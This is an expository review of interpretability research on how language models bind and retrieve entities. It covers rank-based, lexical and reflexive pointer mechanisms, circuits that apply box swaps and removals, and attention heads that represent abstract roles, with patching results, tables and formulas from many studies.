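Beer is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either prompt, so the patch must have carried a rank from one story to the other. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this rank to retrieve the drink.

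Zhou obtained a similar result with lists of four people and their foods. Replacing the state after a question with one from an unrelated list made the model choose the food with the same rank in its own list. This happened in 80.9% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 72.0% in Gemma-3-4B and 51.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In later layers, the patch also began to transfer the food from the other list.

Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. Prakash and colleagues swapped the order indices at the characters and containers in the story. This had little effect when the model recomputed the activations at the drinks, because the address and the pointer then changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model answered with the other drink. The swap changed the answer in layers 20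 to 34.

The same mechanism appeared in the other two models, and in Qwen2.5-14B it also handled stories with three characters. It seems to extend to BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, where the key patches worked in similar layers. However, the order indices occupied different subspaces there. The model may follow the same procedure in both kinds of story, but it does not store the information in the same format.

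### When one character sees another

Some stories also state that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes the right answer to the question about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback brings in information about what Bob has seen.

Researchers patched activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he cannot. Patching activations at the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching them at the question and the tokens after it changed the answer from layer 31 onward. In the layers between, neither patch changed the answer alone, but both together did.

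A lookback predicts this result, because changing only the address or only the pointer breaks their match, while changing both restores it. The experiment does not identify the payload, but Prakash and colleagues suspect that it contains the order index of the character being observed.

### Three ways to point to an answer

Stories with two or three characters are easy to handle by rank. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined what happens with up to 20 groups of related items. They distinguish three mechanisms, which differ in what the pointer at the end of the question contains. Suppose that a text pairs people with foods and drinks, and that the question is what Tim loves:

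- The positional mechanism uses the rank of Tim's pair, such as "fourth", and takes the answer from the pair with that rank. Despite its name, it depends on the order index and not on token position.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word "Tim" and takes the answer from the pair that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, such as "tea", and finds that word in the text.

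A pointer to the answer may seem pointless if the model could simply give the answer. The reason for it is that attention in these models runs only from left to right, so a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store Tim's name at "tea", and a later question about Tim can use that name as an address. But if the question is who loves tea, the answer is "Tim", a word the model processed before it reached "tea". It cannot have stored "tea" there as an address. The reflexive mechanism gets around this in three steps:

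1. The model creates a reference to the word "Tim" and copies it forward to "tea".
2. When "tea" occurs again in the question, the model copies the reference from the first "tea" to the second, and from there to the end of the prompt.
3. An attention head uses the reference as a pointer to find "Tim" and copies the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came before the queried word in the list, they stopped that word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token just after it. Accuracy fell to 6% when they did this in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came after the queried word in the list, accuracy was still 90% even when they stopped the word in the question from attending to all the listed items in every layer. A lexical pointer requires only the identity of the queried word,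 which is already available at that word's position in the question.

### One patch with three possible results

In normal use, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of texts such as these:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
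| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Person in the question | Tim | Ann |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They took the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt and put it in the same place in the original one. The model's answer then depends on what the patch contains:

- A rank leads to jam, because Ann is in the second pair of the second text and jam is in the second pair of the original.
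- The name Ann leads to ale, which she loves in the original.
- A pointer to pie leads to pie, which also occurs in the original.
- If the patch has no effect, the model still answers tea.

Pie is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have contained the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer that did not occur in the original text, such as cod in place of pie. A patch containing the finished answer would have made the model output cod. In Gemma 2 2B, patching the last layer before retrieval did not have this effect, but patching one layer later did. The earlier patch must have contained a pointer that works only if its target is in the text. The result from the later patch also rules out a separate process that stops the model from outputting absent items.

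### Weak retrieval from the middle of a list

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three from Gemma 2, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. They designed ten tasks about topics such as objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and Python dictionaries. All nine models did two of the tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all answers when the patch pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% when it pointed to a middle group. Many of the remaining answers came from the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The rest were mostly items from groups near the one the patch pointed to, as if the model had encoded the position only approximately.

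The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last, as one would expect from left-to-right attention. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle.

These percentages measure how often the model follows each mechanism when a patch makes them indicate different items, so they are not error rates. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism indicate the same item as the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave that item. An imprecise rank can therefore still lead to the right answer if a name or a direct pointer narrows it down.

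Lists with more groups are also longer, and length alone could have caused the pattern. To check, the researchers added filler to shorter lists until they were as long as the 20-group lists. The results changed only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

The models seem to track rank poorly in the middle because they represent the middle ranks too similarly. Probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the activations, but often confused those in between. In Zhou's experiments with lists of up to eight facts, the distance between a rank's vector and its nearest neighbor explained 82% of the within-model variation in how well an order vector retrieved the fact with that rank. Retrieval was best for the first fact and often improved slightly at the last, perhaps because the last rank has a neighbor on only one side.

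### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's score for the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\bigr) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ centered on the correct rank, and its width $\sigma$ varies with the rank. Neighboring groups also get some of the score from this curve, which explains the near misses. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group, because $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for that group and 0 for all others. The weights $w$ set the strength of each term.

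There are 8,000 possible combinations of the three groups in a list of 20. The researchers patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times for each combination and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. The table gives its accuracy on questions about musicians as a similarity score, which is 1 if the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

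| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact rank instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
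| Bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact rank only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as 95% agreement, though this does not mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers. An exact rank alone, which they call the prevailing view, averages 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely. Much of its low score comes from assuming that the rank is exact, since the bell curve alone does far better.

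The formula also fits Qwen2.5-7B well, with scores from 0.92 to 0.95. It is a simplification because it just adds the three terms. In the models, the lexical signal is stronger when it points near the right rank and weaker when it points near the target of the reflexive signal.

### Longer texts

Because real documents contain more than lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues placed filler sentences between the groups in the box task, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same up to about ten times the original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one gained slightly, even though it encoded rank less precisely. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable information about rank for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

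This could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents, a problem known as "lost in the middle". The evidence for that explanation comes from one small model and one task, and the filler contained nothing that the model needed to bind. Varying the wording of each group made no difference in separate tests on two models.

### How design and training change the mixture

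The balance between the mechanisms varies across language models. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the patching test on 22 models with lists of 20 groups. Thirteen supply information about token position in the same way in every layer. The other nine, including Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary the method between layers.

Of the three mechanisms, the positional one determined the most answers in all 13 uniform models, but in none of the nine mixed ones. In Qwen2.5-72B, it determined 46% of all answers, the lexical mechanism 8% and the reflexive mechanism 16%. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the figures were 17%, 33% and 28%. Some differences were much smaller, such as in Llama-3.1-8B, where the positional mechanism led the lexical one by only one percentage point.

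Training also affects which mechanism a model uses. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer on texts that link colors to shapes and shapes to labels. It learned to answer perfectly on lists of up to eight shapes, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. Patching showed that it relied almost entirely on rank. The researchers then trained it on images of the shapes, which have no natural reading order, and then on a mixture of images and text. After this training, it relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

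Some of this gain may come from experience with a wider range of token positions. Inserting meaningless tokens into the training texts, without any images, raised accuracy to 57.5%. The experiment still shows that a mechanism can ignore names and generalize poorly, since a model that finds items only by rank does badly when a list contains ranks it did not use in training.

### Which mechanisms depend on names

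The positional mechanism ignores names only after the model has converted the name in the question into its rank in the list. Zhou tracked this conversion across layers using lists that put the same four names in different orders. In the first layer, the name in the question explained 93% to 99% of the differences between the model's states after the four questions. By the middle layers, the name explained almost none of the differences, and rank explained them instead. Retrieval could therefore fail before any rank is available if the model cannot match the name to its earlier occurrence.

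The lexical and reflexive mechanisms use token identity for longer. When the question in the second text was about someone absent from the original, such as Max instead of Ann, the lexical pointer had nothing to match, so Gemma 2 2B relied on its imprecise encoding of rank. The lexical mechanism therefore depends on which token the pointer identifies but, like an induction head, may not depend on the token's meaning.

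The experiments do not establish whether these mechanisms are independent of content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged over 23 to 80 ordinary words or letters for each role and did not test unseen tokens.

Their results suggest some predictions about renaming, but these are inferences, not findings. Replacing every name with another familiar and distinctive one should make little difference. Similar names should cause more errors, because a lexical pointer to one could partly match the other. These errors should be worst in the middle of a long list, where rank is least able to correct them, and for answers that come last in their group. Unseen tokens with nearly identical embeddings would be an extreme case of similar names.

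### A test with similar names

Enouen and Galhotra tested part of this prediction with three 665-million-parameter models that differ only in their attention layers. The standard model can attend to the whole text in every layer. In the local and hybrid models, half of the layers attend only to nearby tokens. The hybrid's full-range layers also receive no direct information about token position. In the box task, the lexical mechanism determined 69% of the hybrid model's answers, 57% of the standard model's, and 47% of the local model's.

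The researchers hid four keys, each paired with a seven-digit number, in a long text and asked for the number paired with one of them. Each key was four words in random order, and the keys had zero to three words in common. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Words shared by the keys | Standard | Local | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
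| 1 | 90.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

All three models did worse when the keys were similar. As predicted, the hybrid lost the most, dropping 31 points between zero and two shared words, compared with 12 for the standard model and 17 for the local one.

Results from texts of 32,000 tokens make the link to the lexical mechanism less certain. Over the same range, the local model lost 25 points, the hybrid 29 and the standard model only 14, although the local model relied on the lexical mechanism about as much as the standard model did. However, about half of the local model's mistakes contained none of the four numbers, while at least 82% of the hybrid's gave the number of a competing key. Most of the standard model's mistakes were also mix-ups between keys, but it made fewer of them.

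Enouen and Galhotra measured the mechanisms in the box task, but not in the key task, where the models had to select between similar keys. Patching activations during the key task would show whether a lexical pointer causes the hybrid to select the wrong key.

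## Interventions in language models: circuits that follow changing assignments

When a text swaps the contents of two boxes, the language models tested so far seem to keep the original bindings and work out the effect of the swap only when a question arrives. A few dozen attention heads can perform most of this computation for a single swap. The studies have not tested whether the same heads would work with unseen or misleading names.

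### Early circuit studies

The first circuit studies used texts in which no binding changes. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable x in short arithmetic problems. They ran the model on pairs of problems and gave each of its 1,640 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. In the first problem, they replaced each component's output $v$ with

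$$w_i v + (1 - w_i)v'$$

where $v'$ is its output in the second problem. They then trained the weights to replace as few components as possible while meeting two conditions:

- If x has a different value in the second problem, the model should give the second problem's answer.
- If the second problem only exchanges addition and subtraction, the model should keep its original answer.

The search selected nine heads and one multilayer perceptron. On new problems, replacing these ten components met the first condition in 84% of cases and the second in 82%. Replacing them worked about as well for multiplication, which the search had not used. Without the second condition, the search selected late perceptrons that probably carry the final answer instead of the value of x.

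Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a forerunner of the lookback study, traced a longer route in Llama-7B. Their texts place objects in seven boxes with random letters as labels. They used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another, and found 72 heads that work in four steps:

1. At the first mention of a box, heads collect information about that part of the text.
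2. At the box's letter in the question, heads detect the position of the right object.
3. At the last token, heads receive this position.
4. Other heads at the last token use the position to find the object and copy it.

With all other heads fixed at their average outputs, the circuit answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Fine-tuning (further training) on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy to 82%. The original 72 heads alone reached 72% or 73% in the fine-tuned models. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the step 4 heads from a fine-tuned model into the original one, the original did as well as the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly strengthened an existing circuit, although it also added heads to it.

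### Two ways to handle a swap

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg added a change to the task:

```
Box R: rabbit     Box S: sock     Box T: toy
Swap the contents of R and S.
What is in Box R?
```

The answer is the sock, and a model could find it in two ways. It could rewrite the whole state at the swap, storing the sock with Box R and the rabbit with Box S, and then answer by an ordinary lookup. Or it could use what Oh and Demberg call retrieval-conditioned rebinding, keeping the original pairs, storing the swap separately, and applying it only when asked about a box.

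Suppose the original pairs have the binding numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the text swaps the contents of boxes $i$ and $j$. Let $\rho_{i,j}(k)$ be the number of the object that a question about box $k$ now requires. Then

$$\rho_{i,j}(i) = j, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(j) = i, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(k) = k \ \text{ for any other box } k$$

Box R has the number 0, and $\rho_{0,1}(0) = 1$, so the model retrieves object 1, the sock. For Box S the formula gives object 0, the rabbit, and for Box T it gives object 2, the toy.

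Both methods give the same answers, so only interventions can distinguish them. Attention runs only from left to right, so the model cannot change its activations at the original words. If it rewrites the state, it must store the new version at the swap sentence or later.

### Where the swap takes effect

Oh and Demberg patched the residual stream of Gemma2-9B at each position and layer, using pairs of texts that differ in one box or object. Information about the sock stayed at the word "sock" until the later layers, then went directly to the end of the prompt. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. This suggests that the model did not rewrite the state, because information about the sock should then have passed through the swap sentence too.

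The researchers then compared patches at the full stop after the swap with patches at the final colon, where the model answers. Patches at the colon had a stronger effect, but this would be true under either hypothesis, because the answer has to reach that position. Asking about each box in turn was more informative. If the model had stored a complete new state at the full stop, the patch there should have affected the answers for all three boxes, but it affected only the answer for the box in the original question. The results were similar with five boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap.

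This is good evidence that the model does not store a complete new state at the full stop. However, a test that patches one token at a time could still miss a state spread over several tokens.

### The heads that apply the swap

Oh and Demberg next used path patching to find the heads involved, working backward from the answer. They selected 145 candidates in five groups and removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. The table lists the groups in the order information passes through them.

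| Group | Function | Heads left in Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| E, binding anchor | Records which box has which binding | 0 |
| D, swap position transmitter | Passes this information along the path of the swap | 1 |
| C, position updater | Attends to the box that holds the updated binding | 9 |
| B, dereferencer | Uses the updated binding to select where to look | 17 |
| A, answer retriever | Attends to the object and raises its score | 11 |

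Group E is empty in this model, perhaps because the residual stream already contains the binding information or because other heads supply it.

The remaining 38 of the model's 672 heads gave the right object in 89% of 300 new texts, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Guessing among three objects would give 33%. However, the right object's average lead over the other candidates in the model's output scores (logits) fell from 8.9 with the full model to 2.8 with the circuit, so other heads probably contribute too.

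The researchers tested whether a group selects a location or carries the object itself by replacing only its attention weights at the final colon. They took the new weights from a text that lists Box S first and Box R second, where Box R contains the first pair's object after the swap. If the weights select a location, copying them into the original text should direct the model to the rabbit, the object in that text's first pair.

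With Group B's weights, the rabbit's score rose by 6.79. In a control where the second text had different objects but required the same location, the score of that text's object rose by only 0.26. Group B therefore seems to select a location. Group A had a smaller effect on the rabbit's score, 2.17.

Box R contained the rabbit before the swap, so a patch that only made the model ignore the swap could have raised the same score. A further experiment makes this explanation less likely, at least in Gemma2-9B.

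### Differences between Gemma and Llama

An attention head can match binding numbers by comparing its query at the final colon with the keys of earlier words. Oh and Demberg estimated the binding vectors in Group B's queries and keys by averaging over texts with random words. They then shifted the query from the original binding number to another, swapped the two numbers in the keys, or shifted the query and the original pair's keys together. If the head works this way, the first two changes should each redirect its attention, and the third should leave it where it was.

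The last four columns give the change in the log ratio of attention on the new pair to attention on the original pair. A positive number means attention shifted toward the new pair.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy: circuit / full model | Query | Keys | Both | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
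| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 / 0.71 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma2-9B behaves as the matching hypothesis predicts. Shifting the query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14 and moved the output scores by 4.25 in favor of the other object, while a random vector of the same length moved them by 0.48. The effects in Gemma3-12B follow the same pattern but are small.

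In the Llama models, changing the keys redirects attention, but changing the query has little effect and does not cancel the change in the keys. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry binding information mainly in the keys. But the queries may encode it too, in a form that an average over many texts misses, as Zhou's results for Llama-3.1-8B also suggest.

### Adding and removing objects

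Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion about timing using texts that describe putting objects into boxes, removing them or moving them. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the end of a question about one box. For objects mentioned in the text, probes were nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in that box, compared with about 50% by chance. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% by chance. The model therefore seems to collect information about the box in the question without keeping track of what is in every box.

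Tang and colleagues conclude that the model combines the changes in parallel once the question appears. If it had applied them one after another in successive layers, the layers where the box's earlier contents were easiest to decode should have come before the layers where its final contents were, but they did not.

Putting an object into a box works much like an ordinary binding. The circuit has the same four kinds of heads as the one in Llama-7B and passes positions through the same subspace for both original and added objects. The heads that tie an object to its box do similar work in the two cases, but they are mostly different heads.

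The model handles removal differently, by marking the removed object with a "remove tag" that lowers its score whichever box the question is about. This works on the standard dataset, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
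|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes a hat from Box 0. | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer of CodeLlama-13B corrected 66% of the failures in the first situation, 73% in the second and 24% in the third, which also requires the model to know which change came later. These results are strong evidence for the tag, because the tag hypothesis predicted errors that the original tests could not reveal.

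If models keep old bindings, the old values might also interfere with new ones. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that when a text repeatedly overwrites a value, wrong answers are mostly earlier values of the same key. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. Both results are consistent with models keeping old bindings, but neither identifies the mechanism.

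### Combining many changes

With several swaps, the order matters. Suppose a text swaps boxes 0 and 1, then boxes 1 and 2, and asks about box 2. The model has to undo the latest swap first:

$$\rho_{0,1}(\rho_{1,2}(2)) = \rho_{0,1}(1) = 0$$

The answer is the object that started in box 0. Applying the remappings in the opposite order would wrongly give object 1. The circuit Oh and Demberg found handles one relevant swap, so it does not show how a model would solve such a problem.

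Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models learned one of two methods. In the first, each layer combines neighboring groups of rearrangements, so four rearrangements become two pairs and then a single result. The groups double in length at each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. The second method first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then finds the answer in a way similar to the first. Models that learned the first method generally did better on longer sequences.

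Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models simulate the changes one by one. But unlike the models that answer questions about boxes, these models compute the current state throughout the sequence. One likely reason is that they were trained to predict the state after every rearrangement. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason, that box texts name the objects that change, so a model can look them up later. It is still unknown whether language models use the methods from the rearrangement task on ordinary text.

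### What a recovered circuit leaves open

A small circuit that matches the full model's accuracy may not be the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify which of two people receives a gift. Two of the circuits solved every problem but shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections. The 38 heads in Gemma2-9B may likewise be one of several sufficient sets.

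A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with entity-binding problems and found one circuit that worked well on both. They also compared versions of the same task, changing features such as sentence structure or replacing names with single letters. For entity binding, each version's circuit worked on the other version in only 28 of the 101 pairs they tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

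Circuits with different heads or connections may still use the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models for copying sequences of rare or common tokens. The circuits had different connections, but those found with tokens of one frequency also helped copy tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The study tested copying rather than binding, and even the rare tokens had occurred in training.

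Attention patterns are weaker evidence than interventions. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) switched off heads in Pythia 1B that attended to the right person in the gift task, and accuracy rose by seven percentage points. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) describes three groups of heads in Qwen3-1.7B that choose between "them" and a singular pronoun. Patching supports the claim that these heads are involved, but the account of what each group does relies largely on attention patterns, and Dang and colleagues are unsure whether the circuit is specific to reference. The circuit also depends on meaning, since the model is more likely to treat "Mary and her sister" as a group than "Mary and her bike".

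The swap circuit seems more likely to work independently of content, because binding vectors averaged over random words can redirect its attention in Gemma2-9B. But the boxes were always named with letters and the objects were single tokens, so the 89% accuracy applies only to familiar names, and the circuit could still fail on particular letters. A direct test would keep the 38 heads fixed and give the boxes unseen or misleading names. Searching for a new circuit for the new names would be less informative, since the search could select different heads even if the original ones still worked.

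## Interventions in language models: attention heads that represent abstract symbols

Some attention heads in large language models mainly represent a token's role in a pattern, such as "same as the first item", instead of the token itself. They help models continue patterns made of arbitrary tokens. When a researcher moved this role signal between prompts with no tokens in common, the signal kept nearly all its effect in one model but lost a quarter to a half in two others. The heads that are responsible for a task are also sensitive to the format of the prompt, so it is debatable whether "symbol" is the right word for what they represent.

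### A pattern made of arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models on the ABA and ABB rules that Marcus and colleagues had played to infants. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and an unfinished third:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is ks, because the third item repeats the first. Under the ABB rule it would be ixe. The tokens are random, and none occurs in more than one example, so knowing which tokens usually go together does not help. Llama-3.1-70B answered 95% of these prompts correctly.

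An ordinary induction head would not predict the answer, ks, because the last token is a caret and ks never followed an earlier caret. The tokens that did are ilege, iac, yi, ptest and ixe. The model has to detect the pattern the examples share, even though the carets are the only tokens they have in common.

These tokens are reassigned names because they come from the model's ordinary vocabulary. Many are word fragments with little meaning of their own, so they rarely conflict with their roles the way misleading names do.

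### From tokens to roles and back

According to Yang and colleagues, the model solves the problem in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn tokens into roles. At the second iac, such a head finds the matching iac at the start of the line. It copies the position of that token within the example, "first item", but not the token itself. The same happens at the second ptest, so both examples now end with the same role, A.
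2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next role. At the final caret, they attend to the ends of the two examples, find role A there, and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the role back into a token. They use A as a pointer to the first item of the unfinished line and copy ks.

With an ABB prompt, the match is at the second item, so the predicted role is B and the retrieval heads copy ixe.

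The idea for the first stage came from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose attention compares tokens but passes on separate learned vectors that contain no information about those tokens. An ordinary attention head can pass on information about the token, so it has to learn to leave that out. The last stage is a form of dereferencing and works only if the model has already bound ks to its role. Yang and colleagues assume that something like Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors does this, but they did not test that assumption.

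### Separating a role from a token

To find the heads for each stage, Yang and colleagues used activation patching with prompts that differ in either the role or the token of the answer:

| | Original | Different role | Different token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | iac, ilege, iac | ilege, iac, iac | iac, ilege, iac |
| Second example | ptest, yi, ptest | yi, ptest, ptest | ptest, yi, ptest |
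| Unfinished example | ks, ixe | ixe, ks | ixe, ks |
| Answer | ks | ks | ixe |
| Role of the answer | A | B | A |

Suppose a head's output from the "different role" prompt replaces its output in the original. If the head carries the token, the answer should not change, because it is ks in both prompts. If the head carries the role, the model should look for role B in the original prompt and answer ixe. Ixe is not the answer to either prompt on its own, so the patch cannot simply have transferred a finished answer.

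The "different token" prompt tests the opposite case. A head that carries the role should have no effect, while one that carries the token should change the answer to ixe.

The researchers measured the effect of each patch with a mediation score. Let $f(y)$ be the model's output score for token $y$ before the patch and $f^*(y)$ its score afterward. Then

$$s = \bigl[f^*(\text{ixe}) - f^*(\text{ks})\bigr] - \bigl[f(\text{ixe}) - f(\text{ks})\bigr]$$

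If ixe is 5 points behind ks before the patch and 1 point behind afterward, the mediation score is −1 − (−5) = 4. The model still answers ks, so the score can be positive even when the answer doesn't change. The strongest single heads in Llama-3.1-70B scored only about 0.5 to 1.2, which suggests that each stage depends on several heads.

The patches had effects where the hypothesis predicts. Changing the role had an effect in early layers at the ends of the examples, then in middle layers at the final caret. Changing the token had an effect in later layers at the final caret.

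### What the heads attend to and represent

Attention patterns fit the same account. At the third item of an example, symbol abstraction heads attend to the first item in ABA prompts and the second in ABB prompts. At the final caret, symbolic induction heads attend to the ends of the examples, and retrieval heads attend to the item that the model should copy.

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same, even if the tokens differ. If it represents tokens, its outputs should be similar whenever the token is the same. The table shows how strongly the actual similarities correlate with each prediction.

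| Heads | Correlation with roles | Correlation with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads keep some information about the token, but they mostly represent its role, and they do so consistently across different tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish roles A and B from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was 98.6% accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads.

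In a final test, the researchers switched off the heads for one stage at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are both necessary and sufficient for the task. They use "sufficient" to mean that changing the heads' outputs changes the model's output as predicted. That is weaker than showing that the heads can do the task on their own, as Oh and Demberg did for the 38 heads of their swap circuit.

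### Other language models

The researchers repeated the patching experiments in 12 more models, for a total of 13 from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. With ten examples, all the models except the four GPT-2 versions were almost perfect at the task, and they all had significant heads for each stage in the expected order.

The GPT-2 models did poorly. They had symbolic induction and retrieval heads but very few symbol abstraction heads for the ABA rule and none for ABB. This links symbol abstraction, the first stage, to success, although the GPT-2 models are also older and smaller than the others. Size alone may not explain the difference, since small transformers can learn abstract patterns when their training data consist of such patterns. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that two layers are enough.

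### What additional examples change

Small models often fail when given only one example. Gemma 2-2B gets 17% of ABA prompts right with one example, but 93% with four and 99% with ten. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found evidence that more examples strengthen a process that is already under way, rather than causing the model to use new heads.

All three stages were detectable with a single example in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. As the number of examples grew, mostly the same heads ranked highest in each stage in Gemma, but their mediation scores increased by up to eight times. The highest-ranked heads in Qwen changed more, partly because they swapped ranks.

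Wessel then tested whether the stronger signals would help when the model had only one example, by saving the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples and inserting them into a prompt with only the last of those examples. The table shows how this affected Gemma's accuracy on the ABA rule.

| Heads patched | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Random other heads | 9% |
| Symbol abstraction | 20% |
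| Symbolic induction | 71% |
| Retrieval | 67% |
| All three stages | 88% |

The model can therefore use the signal even when it sees only one example. But these two prompts have the same answer, so patching in the retrieval heads' outputs may simply copy the answer token. Wessel argues that copying the answer would have raised accuracy to the 99% the model reaches with ten examples. This argument is not conclusive, because a patch could transfer the answer imperfectly.

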